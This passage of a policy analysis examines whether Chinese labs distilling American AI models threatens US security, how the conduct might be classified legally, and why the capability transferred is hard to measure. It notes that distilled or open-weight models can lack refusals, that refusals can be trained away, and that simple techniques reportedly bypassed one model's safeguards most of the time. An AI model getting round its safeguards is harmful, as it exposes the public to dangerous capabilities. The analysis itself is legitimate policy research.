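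A distiller also seems to borrow fairly little computing power directly. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but if Claude uses 100 billion weights at a time, 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, around forty times as many. Claude's answers are valuable mainly because a developer without a model as good as Claude could not have produced them on its own chips, and because they may spare it some failed experiments.

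The US government has itself also relaxed the controls. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial, as Khawam notes. An official could consistently favour selling some chips and object to unauthorised distillation, but officials who are considering such sales will find it harder to argue that losing some computing advantage is intolerable.

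Distillation may also mislead policymakers about whether the controls work. If a Chinese company releases a strong model that seems to have cost very little, policymakers may conclude that the controls have failed, when part of the progress came from American models. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them. The risk of such a mistake is a good reason to find out how much Chinese companies distil, but it does not by itself justify punishing them.

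### Copied models lack the original's safeguards

US developers train their models to refuse help with things like biological weapons, and run separate filters to catch such requests. Another developer can train a new model on those models' answers and give it their skills without either protection. If that developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use those skills. In his April memorandum, Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip" security protocols from the resulting models, according to Asia Times. The Decoder reports that he also raised a concern that has little to do with weapons, which is that this undermines the mechanisms that keep AI "ideologically neutral" and "truth-seeking".

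"Strip" is a slightly misleading word, because the copier's model usually never had the safeguards. The filters run on the provider's computers, so the copier doesn't receive them through the API. A model can learn refusals if the copier includes them in its training data, but a copier looking for coding skill has no reason to do that. DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, so developers evidently can distil restrictions when they want them. The provider's safeguards also limit what a copier can take directly. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the copier gets no useful training example from that request.

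A distilled model does not seem to differ in kind from any other open-weight release. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away, whether the model comes from Moonshot, OpenAI or Nvidia, and the White House supports open-weight models. The missing safeguards therefore add to the danger only if distillation gave the model dangerous skills it would otherwise have lacked. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether existing open-weight models already offer as much help.

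Wildeford and Bearman have a partial reply. Several AI companies decide whether to release a model by its "marginal risk", the danger it would add to what is already available. A capable Chinese model with weak safeguards raises that baseline and gives American companies an excuse to release riskier models of their own. A Chinese model built without distillation would have the same effect, but it means the harm from a copied model may extend beyond that model.

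### The gains reach the Chinese military

If the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses Chinese commercial models, and distillation improves those models, then American AI companies are unintentionally helping the PLA.

The military use is well documented. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese firm on a system powered by DeepSeek. Khawam reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. Wildeford and Bearman add that pilots were already under way and that Chinese public security bodies also use the models. They also cite research from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found Russian military developers have adapted Qwen and DeepSeek models for intelligence work in Ukraine on computers cut off from outside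 networks.

The evidence that distillation improved these systems is much weaker. Both IAPS and Wildeford and Bearman rely on a CSET study of over 9,000 PLA requests for proposals, which found that the military wanted AI, including DeepSeek models, for its operations. But those requests date from 2023 and 2024, and DeepSeek did not release V3 until the last week of 2024. They show that the PLA wanted this technology, but are little evidence that it received skills distilled from American models. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's relatively few exchanges with Claude may have been close to ordinary industry practice, and points out that its models are nonetheless among China's most powerful. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, which concern OpenAI's own models, could change that assessment. The Reuters review of Chinese military papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried, is more direct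 evidence, because it found researchers training defence systems on American models' outputs.

Some advocates claim more than their sources support. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems powered by Chinese AI. For this claim, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cites a Washington Post article whose headline is about Chinese firms marketing intelligence that exposes US forces. Selling intelligence is also serious, but neither claim is evidence about distillation.

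Without distillation, the PLA would presumably still use DeepSeek, but a somewhat worse version. The difference may not matter much for summarising documents. CNAS makes a better case about hacking. It warns that Chinese models with the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would let groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has gained footholds in US critical infrastructure, carry out intrusions that are faster and harder to detect. A modest improvement could matter in hacking because an intruder may need only one flaw that defenders have missed.

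### A copied skill speeds up the next model

AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research. Anthropic has said, "We build Claude with Claude", and MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a developer who copies a strong coding agent therefore gets both the agent and help building the next model, and that the stakes grow with each generation of models.

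A simple model makes it clearer what compounds. Let *C* be the ability of a developer's best model, and suppose that progress depends only on that ability:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = f(C)$$

If a Chinese developer is seven months behind, about the average lag since 2023, and distilling a model once saves it three months, it is then four months behind. Without further copying, it stays four months behind however fast progress becomes. But if progress accelerates, each month of lag means a larger gap in capability, so the same three months are worth more. The United States also has more computing power, which would probably let it progress faster from the same level of capability and regain some of those three months. The argument is therefore strongest against repeated distillation of each new model.

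The investor Kevin Xu, quoted by Interconnects, argues nearly the opposite. He thinks that Chinese companies dependent on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and that cutting them off might make them stronger in the long run. His argument is less convincing if those companies still do their own research, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a former State Department adviser, says they do. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of agents as homegrown. Fedasiuk expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Lambert adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to distill from, which makes access to Claude or GPT less necessary.

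### Cheap copies take revenue from US research

American AI companies fund research largely with investors' money and hope to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent about $18 billion on computing for research since 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Wildeford and Bearman cite. If competitors distil the resulting models and sell the copies cheaply or give them away, American companies may earn less, spend less on research and lose their lead. If that lead matters to national security, the government has a reason to protect the companies' revenue.

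Every step of the argument before the last is about economics. A Chinese company that never used an American model could take the same customers by charging less, and so could a French one. If lost revenue is a security threat, then so is ordinary competition, and very few people who make the argument want to claim that. Fedasiuk, for example, says that protecting Anthropic and OpenAI from theft is a national security interest but protecting them from competition is not.

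Fedasiuk argues that distillers gain their advantage through fraud and that the Chinese state helps them turn it into market share, as it did in steel, solar panels and shipbuilding. Steel is an awkward precedent because the United States justified its 2018 steel tariffs on national security grounds but applied them to Canada and the European Union as well as China. This shows how easily a security argument can turn into general protection for an industry. Fedasiuk also warns of hidden flaws in Chinese models and of user data reaching Chinese servers, but both risks would exist even if the developers had never distilled anything.

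He gives no figure for sales lost to distilled models, and neither do Khawam or Wildeford and Bearman. The economic harm is plausible, but it is the weakest of the five security arguments.

### Objections to the whole approach

Most of the evidence comes from companies that compete with those they accuse. Fedasiuk supports sanctions, but he worries about due process if the government punishes a foreign firm based on its accuser's internal analysis. He wants CAISI or another independent body to learn to verify distillation campaigns first. IAPS is less willing to wait and essentially calls for a "precautionary approach", arguing that the potential for harm justifies action whatever the current effect. That approach is reasonable for a possible catastrophe, but less so when the response could itself provoke a trade conflict.

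Critics also object that Washington is punishing a common technique. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry practice that Americans now call theft and a security threat. This objection is stronger against a ban on distillation, which hardly anyone proposes, than against penalties for using thousands of false accounts.

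A broken contract isn't normally a security matter either. Toner described the campaigns to the Senate as "a contractual violation". NSA, CISA and FBI call the distillation "malicious", but one of the main wrongs they describe is a breach of the American companies' terms of use. Xu, writing in Interconnected, compares Anthropic to a restaurant with a sign reserving the right to refuse service. He defends that right, but questions whether a few companies' distillation deserves so much attention from policymakers. The case for calling it a security problem has to rest on the five arguments above, because a company can rewrite its terms of service whenever it likes without affecting the security of the United States.

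Anthropic also faces a charge of hypocrisy. Elon Musk called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", and it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Fedasiuk replies that authors could take Anthropic to an American court and get paid, while Anthropic has no court where it could get Moonshot to pay. The ruling in the books case also helps his argument. The judge had held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and Anthropic's remaining exposure came from how it had obtained pirated copies. The same distinction would excuse training on a competitor's outputs, but not using false accounts to get them. But Sokhansanj makes a good point that is harder for courts to settle. If frontier companies may learn from everybody else's work while the law stops others from learning from theirs, power over AI will become more concentrated.

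### The conflict with exporting American AI

The Trump administration also wants as much of the world as possible to use American AI. One of the three pillars of its July 2025 AI Action Plan is leading in international AI diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An executive order that month created a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software, partly so that other countries would depend less on AI from America's adversaries.

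Most measures against distillation make American models harder to buy. A start-up in Jakarta that has to document its owners, or fears suddenly losing access to its model, can download a Chinese one for free. That fear has some basis. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after the government ordered it to suspend access for all non-US nationals, including citizens of allied countries, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

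Toner warned the Senate that policies aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by restricting how US companies offer their products. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, also worries about cutting off developers around the world from American AI. Even a measure that leaves access open can damage trust. The three agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a foreign customer whom the provider wrongly suspects could unknowingly pay for worse answers.

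Officials can reply that exporting AI to friendly countries is consistent with denying it to China, but the two groups of customers are hard to separate. CNAS found that the software behind many transfer stations is concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, so a provider cannot rely on blocking China alone. Checks strict enough to catch the resellers will also burden honest customers in the countries Washington is trying to win over.

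### What each word allows the government to do

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". Anthropic uses the word "attacks", Fedasiuk uses "free-riding", and Toner describes a contractual violation. Each description leads to different laws and agencies.

| Description | Who acts | Main powers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
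| Breach of terms | The AI company | Closing accounts; civil lawsuits | Reaching a defendant in China |
| Theft | Justice Department; the president | Prosecution; sanctions for stealing trade secrets | Showing that model outputs reveal a trade secret |
| Attack | NSA, CISA and FBI; Justice Department | Warnings, shared intelligence, prosecution for computer crime | Showing more than misuse of an ordinary account |
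| Free-riding | Congress; agencies that buy or regulate AI | Funding for US rivals; disclosure rules | Learning from a competitor is often legal |
| Security threat | Commerce Department; the president | Export restrictions; emergency sanctions | Retaliation and harm to US business |

Another weakness of a contract claim is that a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, an issue identified as "privity" in slides from DePaul University. A developer that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms.

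Distillation is hard to classify as theft under intellectual property law. Sokhansanj rules out copyright, because distillation doesn't copy the model's code and an AI system can't be the author of its outputs. He finds patents a poor fit too. Trade secret law requires reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can receive a model's ordinary answers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court did allow a trade secret claim over mass scraping of public insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Fedasiuk argues that the secret is the model's overall behaviour, which a distiller can extract only by asking a vast number of questions. A court might accept this theory, but IAPS itself calls the trade secret reading "a novel interpretation". If the government adopted that reading, the president could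 use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires him to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company he identifies.

Calling the conduct an attack brings in the security agencies. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting models from being stolen, copied or compromised, according to Government Executive (2026). Calling it an attack also opens the way to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the Act by itself. Sokhansanj thinks that returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might. This fits Anthropic's description of the campaigns fairly well, since it says new accounts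 replaced the ones it banned. But prosecutors would struggle to get defendants out of China.

Concern about free-riding is a reason to consider industrial policy. Fedasiuk wants the Federal Trade Commission to make AI services disclose which base models they use, and the Pentagon to commit to buying services for American open-weight models. These measures would help American developers compete whether or not anyone proved a particular case of distillation.

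Calling this a security problem lets the executive branch use broad powers without first proving theft or hacking in court. The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The president can declare an emergency and impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Khawam recommends starting with these powers partly because the alternatives are legally uncertain or hard to enforce. That makes sense as legal strategy, but it also means that penalties can begin before any judge examines the companies' evidence.

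The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, uses the word "theft" in its title. Its text defines "model extraction attacks" and declares them a threat to national security and foreign policy. The definition depends on unauthorised access, so the government could impose the bill's sanctions without showing that anyone had stolen a trade secret.

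## Can anyone measure how much capability has been transferred?

Nobody has measured it, and outsiders probably never will with much precision. The quantity wanted is the difference between the model a company built and the model it would have built without the American outputs:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

where *A* is ability on an agreed set of tests. Anyone can test the first model once it is on the market, but the second does not exist.

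To measure how much capability was transferred, CNAS explains, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese base model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. The Chinese developer holds the base model and the rest of the training data, and each American company that served the requests has records of only some of the answers. Even if a researcher had all of these, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection of over $1 billion by 2027. The result might also go out of date quickly, because using an American model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a very different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million.

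The developer that trained on the answers is better placed to measure this. AI companies routinely test new data on small models before a big training run, so someone at MiniMax presumably has a rough idea of how much Claude's answers helped, but the company has no reason to publish it.

It is also unclear what "without" should mean. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that MiniMax's model scores 70 when trained on Claude's answers and 60 if MiniMax leaves them out. If MiniMax had lost access to Claude, it would probably have replaced those answers, perhaps with ones from DeepSeek's open-weight models, and might have scored 66. The experiment CNAS describes would put the transfer at 10 points, but cutting off access would have lowered the score by only 4.

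People who disagree about distillation often disagree about how good the substitutes are. CNAS notes that China has a less developed industry for expert-written training data and practice environments than the United States, so Chinese developers may have little to fall back on. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that data from frontier models is a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but doubts that losing it would hamper Chinese developers much.

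### Counting tokens

Because no direct measurement is available, many people use the amount of text exchanged as a proxy. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges but gave no token count. The widely repeated figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens is Lambert's estimate in Interconnects, which assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Dividing his totals by 16 million gives about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which reflects that assumption rather than a measurement.

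The assumption is reasonable for long coding tasks, which made up much of MiniMax's traffic, but other requests can be far shorter. OpenThoughts 3, which includes full reasoning, has about 8,000 tokens per prompt. Lambert puts Tülu 3, a general training dataset from 2024, at about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, or 500 tokens per prompt. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges were that short, they would contain about 8 billion tokens, a fiftieth of Lambert's upper figure. The three agencies' September advisory gave only "billions of tokens", which fits either total.

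Some of the text may also be repeated. A coding agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new request. If the count includes the model's input, the opening instructions in a session of fifty requests are counted fifty times.

CNAS nevertheless uses Lambert's figure to claim that, even divided among the three companies Anthropic named, the tokens would exceed DeepSeek-R1's entire fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". It takes that dataset to be 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens is 50 to 133 billion, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude.

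Dividing by three is also misleading because the companies' shares were so unequal. The table keeps Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange but uses the number of exchanges for each company. It adds Alibaba, which Anthropic accused after CNAS published.

| Company | Exchanges | Implied tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
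| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 45 to 113 |

DeepSeek collected less data from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1. Lambert expected Claude's answers to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next big model, and guessed that they went to a small team that most of the company's model-builders didn't know about. Only Alibaba reaches the hundredfold difference that "orders of magnitude" normally means, and only at the top of its range.

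The 6.4 billion token figure is also a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* multiplied 800,000 examples by an assumed average of 8,000 tokens. A later Epoch AI article assumed 5,000 tokens and got about 4 billion. Around 600,000 of the examples came from an earlier version of R1, and DeepSeek had already filtered them. Comparing this finished dataset with raw traffic is a bit odd, because a developer would discard much of the raw traffic.

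The same traffic looks small next to R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which by Epoch AI's estimate generated about 2 trillion tokens, all of them the model's own attempts. Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens is 8 to 20% of that. Perhaps the fairest comparison is with Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks a set ten times larger would be quite reasonable, so MiniMax collected about as much as an ambitious developer might want for fine-tuning.

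These counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so the true volume is probably larger. But volume is a poor measure of how much a student model benefits. A million answers that the student could already have written are less useful to it than a thousand that it couldn't, and in data cleaning most of the tokens never reach the student.

CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. This is a fair point, but it is weak evidence of how much capability was transferred, because distillation is cheap. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so 325 billion tokens would cost about $8 million, and resellers often charge less. MiniMax must have thought the answers were worth a few million dollars, which is consistent with either a modest or a decisive improvement.

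### Experiments on smaller models

Researchers can run the comparison properly on models they own, and the early results were discouraging for would-be copiers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the resulting models, which had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, but the models improved little on tests of knowledge and reasoning outside the tasks that the training data covered heavily. For a model with 13 billion weights, increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens made essentially no difference.

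Developers now target particular skills, may collect a thousand times as much text as before, and train on reasoning as well as answers. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 contains something close to a with-and-without experiment under these newer conditions. DeepSeek took a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and trained one copy by reinforcement learning on its own attempts and another on R1's reasoning and answers.

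| Model | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (mixed maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

This is the best public evidence that distillation can work very well. Distillation closed almost four fifths of the gap between the ordinary student and the teacher on AIME, but less than half on the other two tests, so even in this case no single number describes the gain.

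The student's score without R1's help could also have been higher with more training. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with much more reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5% on AIME, about the same as R1's. Alibaba didn't say in its announcement where the model's starting examples came from, so some may have been distilled. Still, anyone willing to train for longer could probably have achieved a large part of the gain that seemed to come from R1. For that part, distillation would have saved valuable time and computing power, rather than given the student an ability it could not otherwise have gained.

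Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves by working out how much pre-training ordinary models would need to match the scores of the distilled Qwen models. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI found this difference suspicious and looked for examples that covered a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while using six times fewer tokens, but only part of that saving came from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, but perform only slightly worse on various benchmarks. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini just 56% of the time.

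Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further. It doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold shortage, which is roughly what Chinese developers face. Distillation can save much more computing power when it is used to transfer narrow skills.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) and DeepSeek's paper both describe plain fine-tuning of the Qwen students on R1's text. An outside customer could have done the same if it could see the teacher's reasoning, which American providers mostly hide. In this respect, the R1 evidence is more relevant than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI's article says that the students learnt from R1's full probability distributions, which an API customer cannot get.

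Other studies support the general finding but add little direct evidence about the Chinese companies. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary and proprietary ones and found that distillation gives better performance for the computing power used. They work at Lenovo and were interested in small models for limited hardware, where a large teacher helps most.

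Apple ran the most systematic experiment in early 2025. A team led by Dan Busbridge trained students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, using teachers in a similar size range, according to the newsletter TheSequence. The team found that when a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing power, which grows with the size of the student. Above that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. The experiment concerned pre-training and gave students the teacher's probabilities, so the numbers don't carry over to someone copying Claude. The pattern probably carries over to some extent, since experiments on post-training have also found that the benefit of distillation shrinks as a student gets more good data of its own.

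These results are hard to apply to a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly ninety times as many as the largest student in the table above. Kimi K3 also went through far more training of other kinds. In his August post on natolambert, Lambert argues that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers now accounts for less of a model's final performance than it once did, because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. He thinks it is still very useful when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. He says a developer could collect some problems and use a frontier model's solutions as a first training set, but would still have "A TON of work" left.

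Lambert also thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact on Kimi K3, because of the timing. The US agencies say Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Both could be right if Moonshot used a lot of data to little effect. No published experiment is similar enough to K3's training to show whether that happened.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

US officials often cite the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models as evidence of distillation. The gap itself is hard to measure. Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. It also makes a similar comparison between open-weight and closed models. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this is not the same as comparing Chinese and American models.

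CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own evaluations. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one from April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to hacking skills alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

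| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, cyber | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
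| Open-weight and closed models, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, a lag of four months, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on other cyber tests, a lag of seven months.

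The difference between public and private tests matters because a developer can train on a stronger model's answers to questions that resemble a well-known benchmark, which will make its model look closer to the frontier than it is. But a developer can also tune its model to public benchmarks without any distillation, and Lambert says Chinese companies approach benchmarks differently because they need the publicity.

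In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put China's possible lag at up to nine months. A month earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The two findings may be compatible. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, cites index scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a difference of about 3%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4, which scored about 126 in March 2023, is only 23% behind Fable 5. Percentages on this scale make any gap look small because nearly every model tested scores well over 100.

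### What a narrowing gap can tell us

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from October 2026, uses Epoch AI's index to show "rapid convergence". Approximate values read from the chart put the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 are 5 points apart. SCSP adds that convergence doesn't establish causation and that China has made genuine engineering gains.

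The timing fits poorly with the idea that distillation was the main cause of the convergence. Almost all of the convergence happened before January 2025, and the agencies say only that the extraction began "no later than" the end of 2024. The gap then tripled during 2025, when they say the extraction was well under way. The Chinese companies may still have gained from distillation, since American developers were also moving quickly and the gap might have grown even more without it. But the size of the gap shows no obvious correlation with the known campaigns.

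The general difficulty is that several causes have the same effect. As a rough model, treat a developer's effective computing power *E* as a product:

$$E = H \times R \times D$$

where *H* is the computing power of its chips, *R* is how efficiently its research lets it use them, and *D* is the multiplier from distillation. Benchmark scores depend on *E*. Suppose a Chinese model performs as if its maker had four times the computing power anyone thought it had. Smuggled chips could account for the whole factor of four. So could distillation, or better algorithms, or a doubling from any two of them. The scores would be identical in each case.

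This problem arises in practice with DeepSeek V4. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that US officials say DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If that is true and DeepSeek also distilled American models, smuggling and distillation each explain less of V4's performance than either would alone. DeepSeek's V4 report omits which chips it used, although its V3 paper included this, so outsiders don't know *H* either.

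Comparing which skills have caught up doesn't show how much capability has been transferred. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. One would expect this pattern from distillation if coding is easier to extract, but also from companies with limited resources that concentrate on skills customers pay for.

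Epoch AI tried another indirect test. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments of its own, so it should spend a larger share of its computing power on final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their research spending when they went public, so Epoch AI could estimate the split. MiniMax devoted a relatively large share to final training, but Zhipu didn't, and final runs took a minority of the computing power at both. Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because the comparison includes only three companies. A high share for final training would also fit a company that learns from published papers.

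The House committees' report of November 2026 uses cyber skills as its main example of a vanishing lead. In the foreword, the chairmen write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They base this on a finding by an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

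The developer was Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had strong cyber capabilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These results are alarming, but a five-month lag is not much shorter than a six-month one. Barry estimates the same model's lag at six to seven months, which would put it level with American models from before Mythos Preview. The lag in cyber seems to be about what it was, but a model that far behind can now do more damage, and anyone can download this one.

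The finding also doesn't show where Zhipu got the skill. Anthropic has accused it of distilling the cyber capabilities of American models, but the test results would look the same if Zhipu had developed those capabilities itself. In July, CAISI had found that Kimi K3, a different company's model, was already ahead of GLM-5.2 and scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Two Chinese developers making similar progress within a few months might have distilled the same American model, drawn on each other's published weights, or used methods that anyone could use.

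### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models, when asked who made them, reply that they are Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert thinks this is some evidence that they were trained on those models' outputs. A model trained to predict the next token learns which words often occur together, and "I'm Claude" is common in text that Claude wrote. He adds that the behaviour probably wouldn't appear without training on Claude's hidden reasoning, so he takes it as a sign that developers got around the API's restrictions.

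As with ChatGPT-like phrasing, though, a model can learn to identify itself as another model from an ordinary crawl of the web. In December 2023, people who questioned Google's Gemini Pro in Chinese found that it sometimes said it was Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The likely reason is that Ernie's answers were widespread on the Chinese web. It is hard to believe that Google had been secretly distilling Ernie.

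The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often distilled models call themselves Claude than other models do. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models trained on large amounts of Claude's output would sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 30% of models trained only on a recent crawl of the web would too. Seeing a model call itself Claude would then double the odds that it was distilled, which is useful but far from proof. Nobody has published real figures, but the share for web-trained models is probably rising as more of the web comes from AI.

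If a model doesn't call itself Claude, that is even weaker evidence of how it was trained than if it does, because a developer can delete the word "Claude" from the training data in a few minutes. Checking for the name therefore mostly catches careless developers.

A model's style is harder to remove. "Slop forensics" identifies words and phrases that one model uses unusually often, and compares these signatures to build something like a family tree of models. Epoch AI says the tree could be read as showing that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but isn't sure how seriously to take this. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic might have trained its models on DeepSeek's data. A resemblance between two models doesn't show which was trained on the other's outputs, or whether both were trained on a third model's. If Zhipu trained a model on the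 outputs of a Moonshot model that had been trained on Claude's, Zhipu's model might sound like Claude even if Zhipu had never accessed Claude.

Even a perfect trace would only identify the teacher model, without measuring how much capability was transferred. The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained picked up ChatGPT's style without much of its ability, so a student can closely resemble its teacher even when it has gained little capability. A model could also gain skill while copying hardly any of Claude's words, if its developer used Claude only to grade the model's attempts.

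| Measure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of exchanges | That someone wanted the outputs, and which skills they were after | How much of the text they used, or how much it helped |
| Controlled experiments | That a stronger model's answers can greatly improve a smaller model on some tests | The gain for a particular frontier-scale Chinese model |
| Capability gaps | Roughly how far behind a model is on the chosen tests | Whether distillation, research or extra chips narrowed the gap |
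| Stylistic traces | That another model's text probably got into the training data | Whether it came from an account or the open web, and how much skill came with it |

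## How do excluded companies get access, and who can see it?

The main US developers don't sell to customers in China, but users there can still reach Claude or GPT through several kinds of intermediary. Most of these intermediaries hide some information from the company that runs the model, and those that know the customer's identity usually have little reason to disclose it.

### Who the developers exclude

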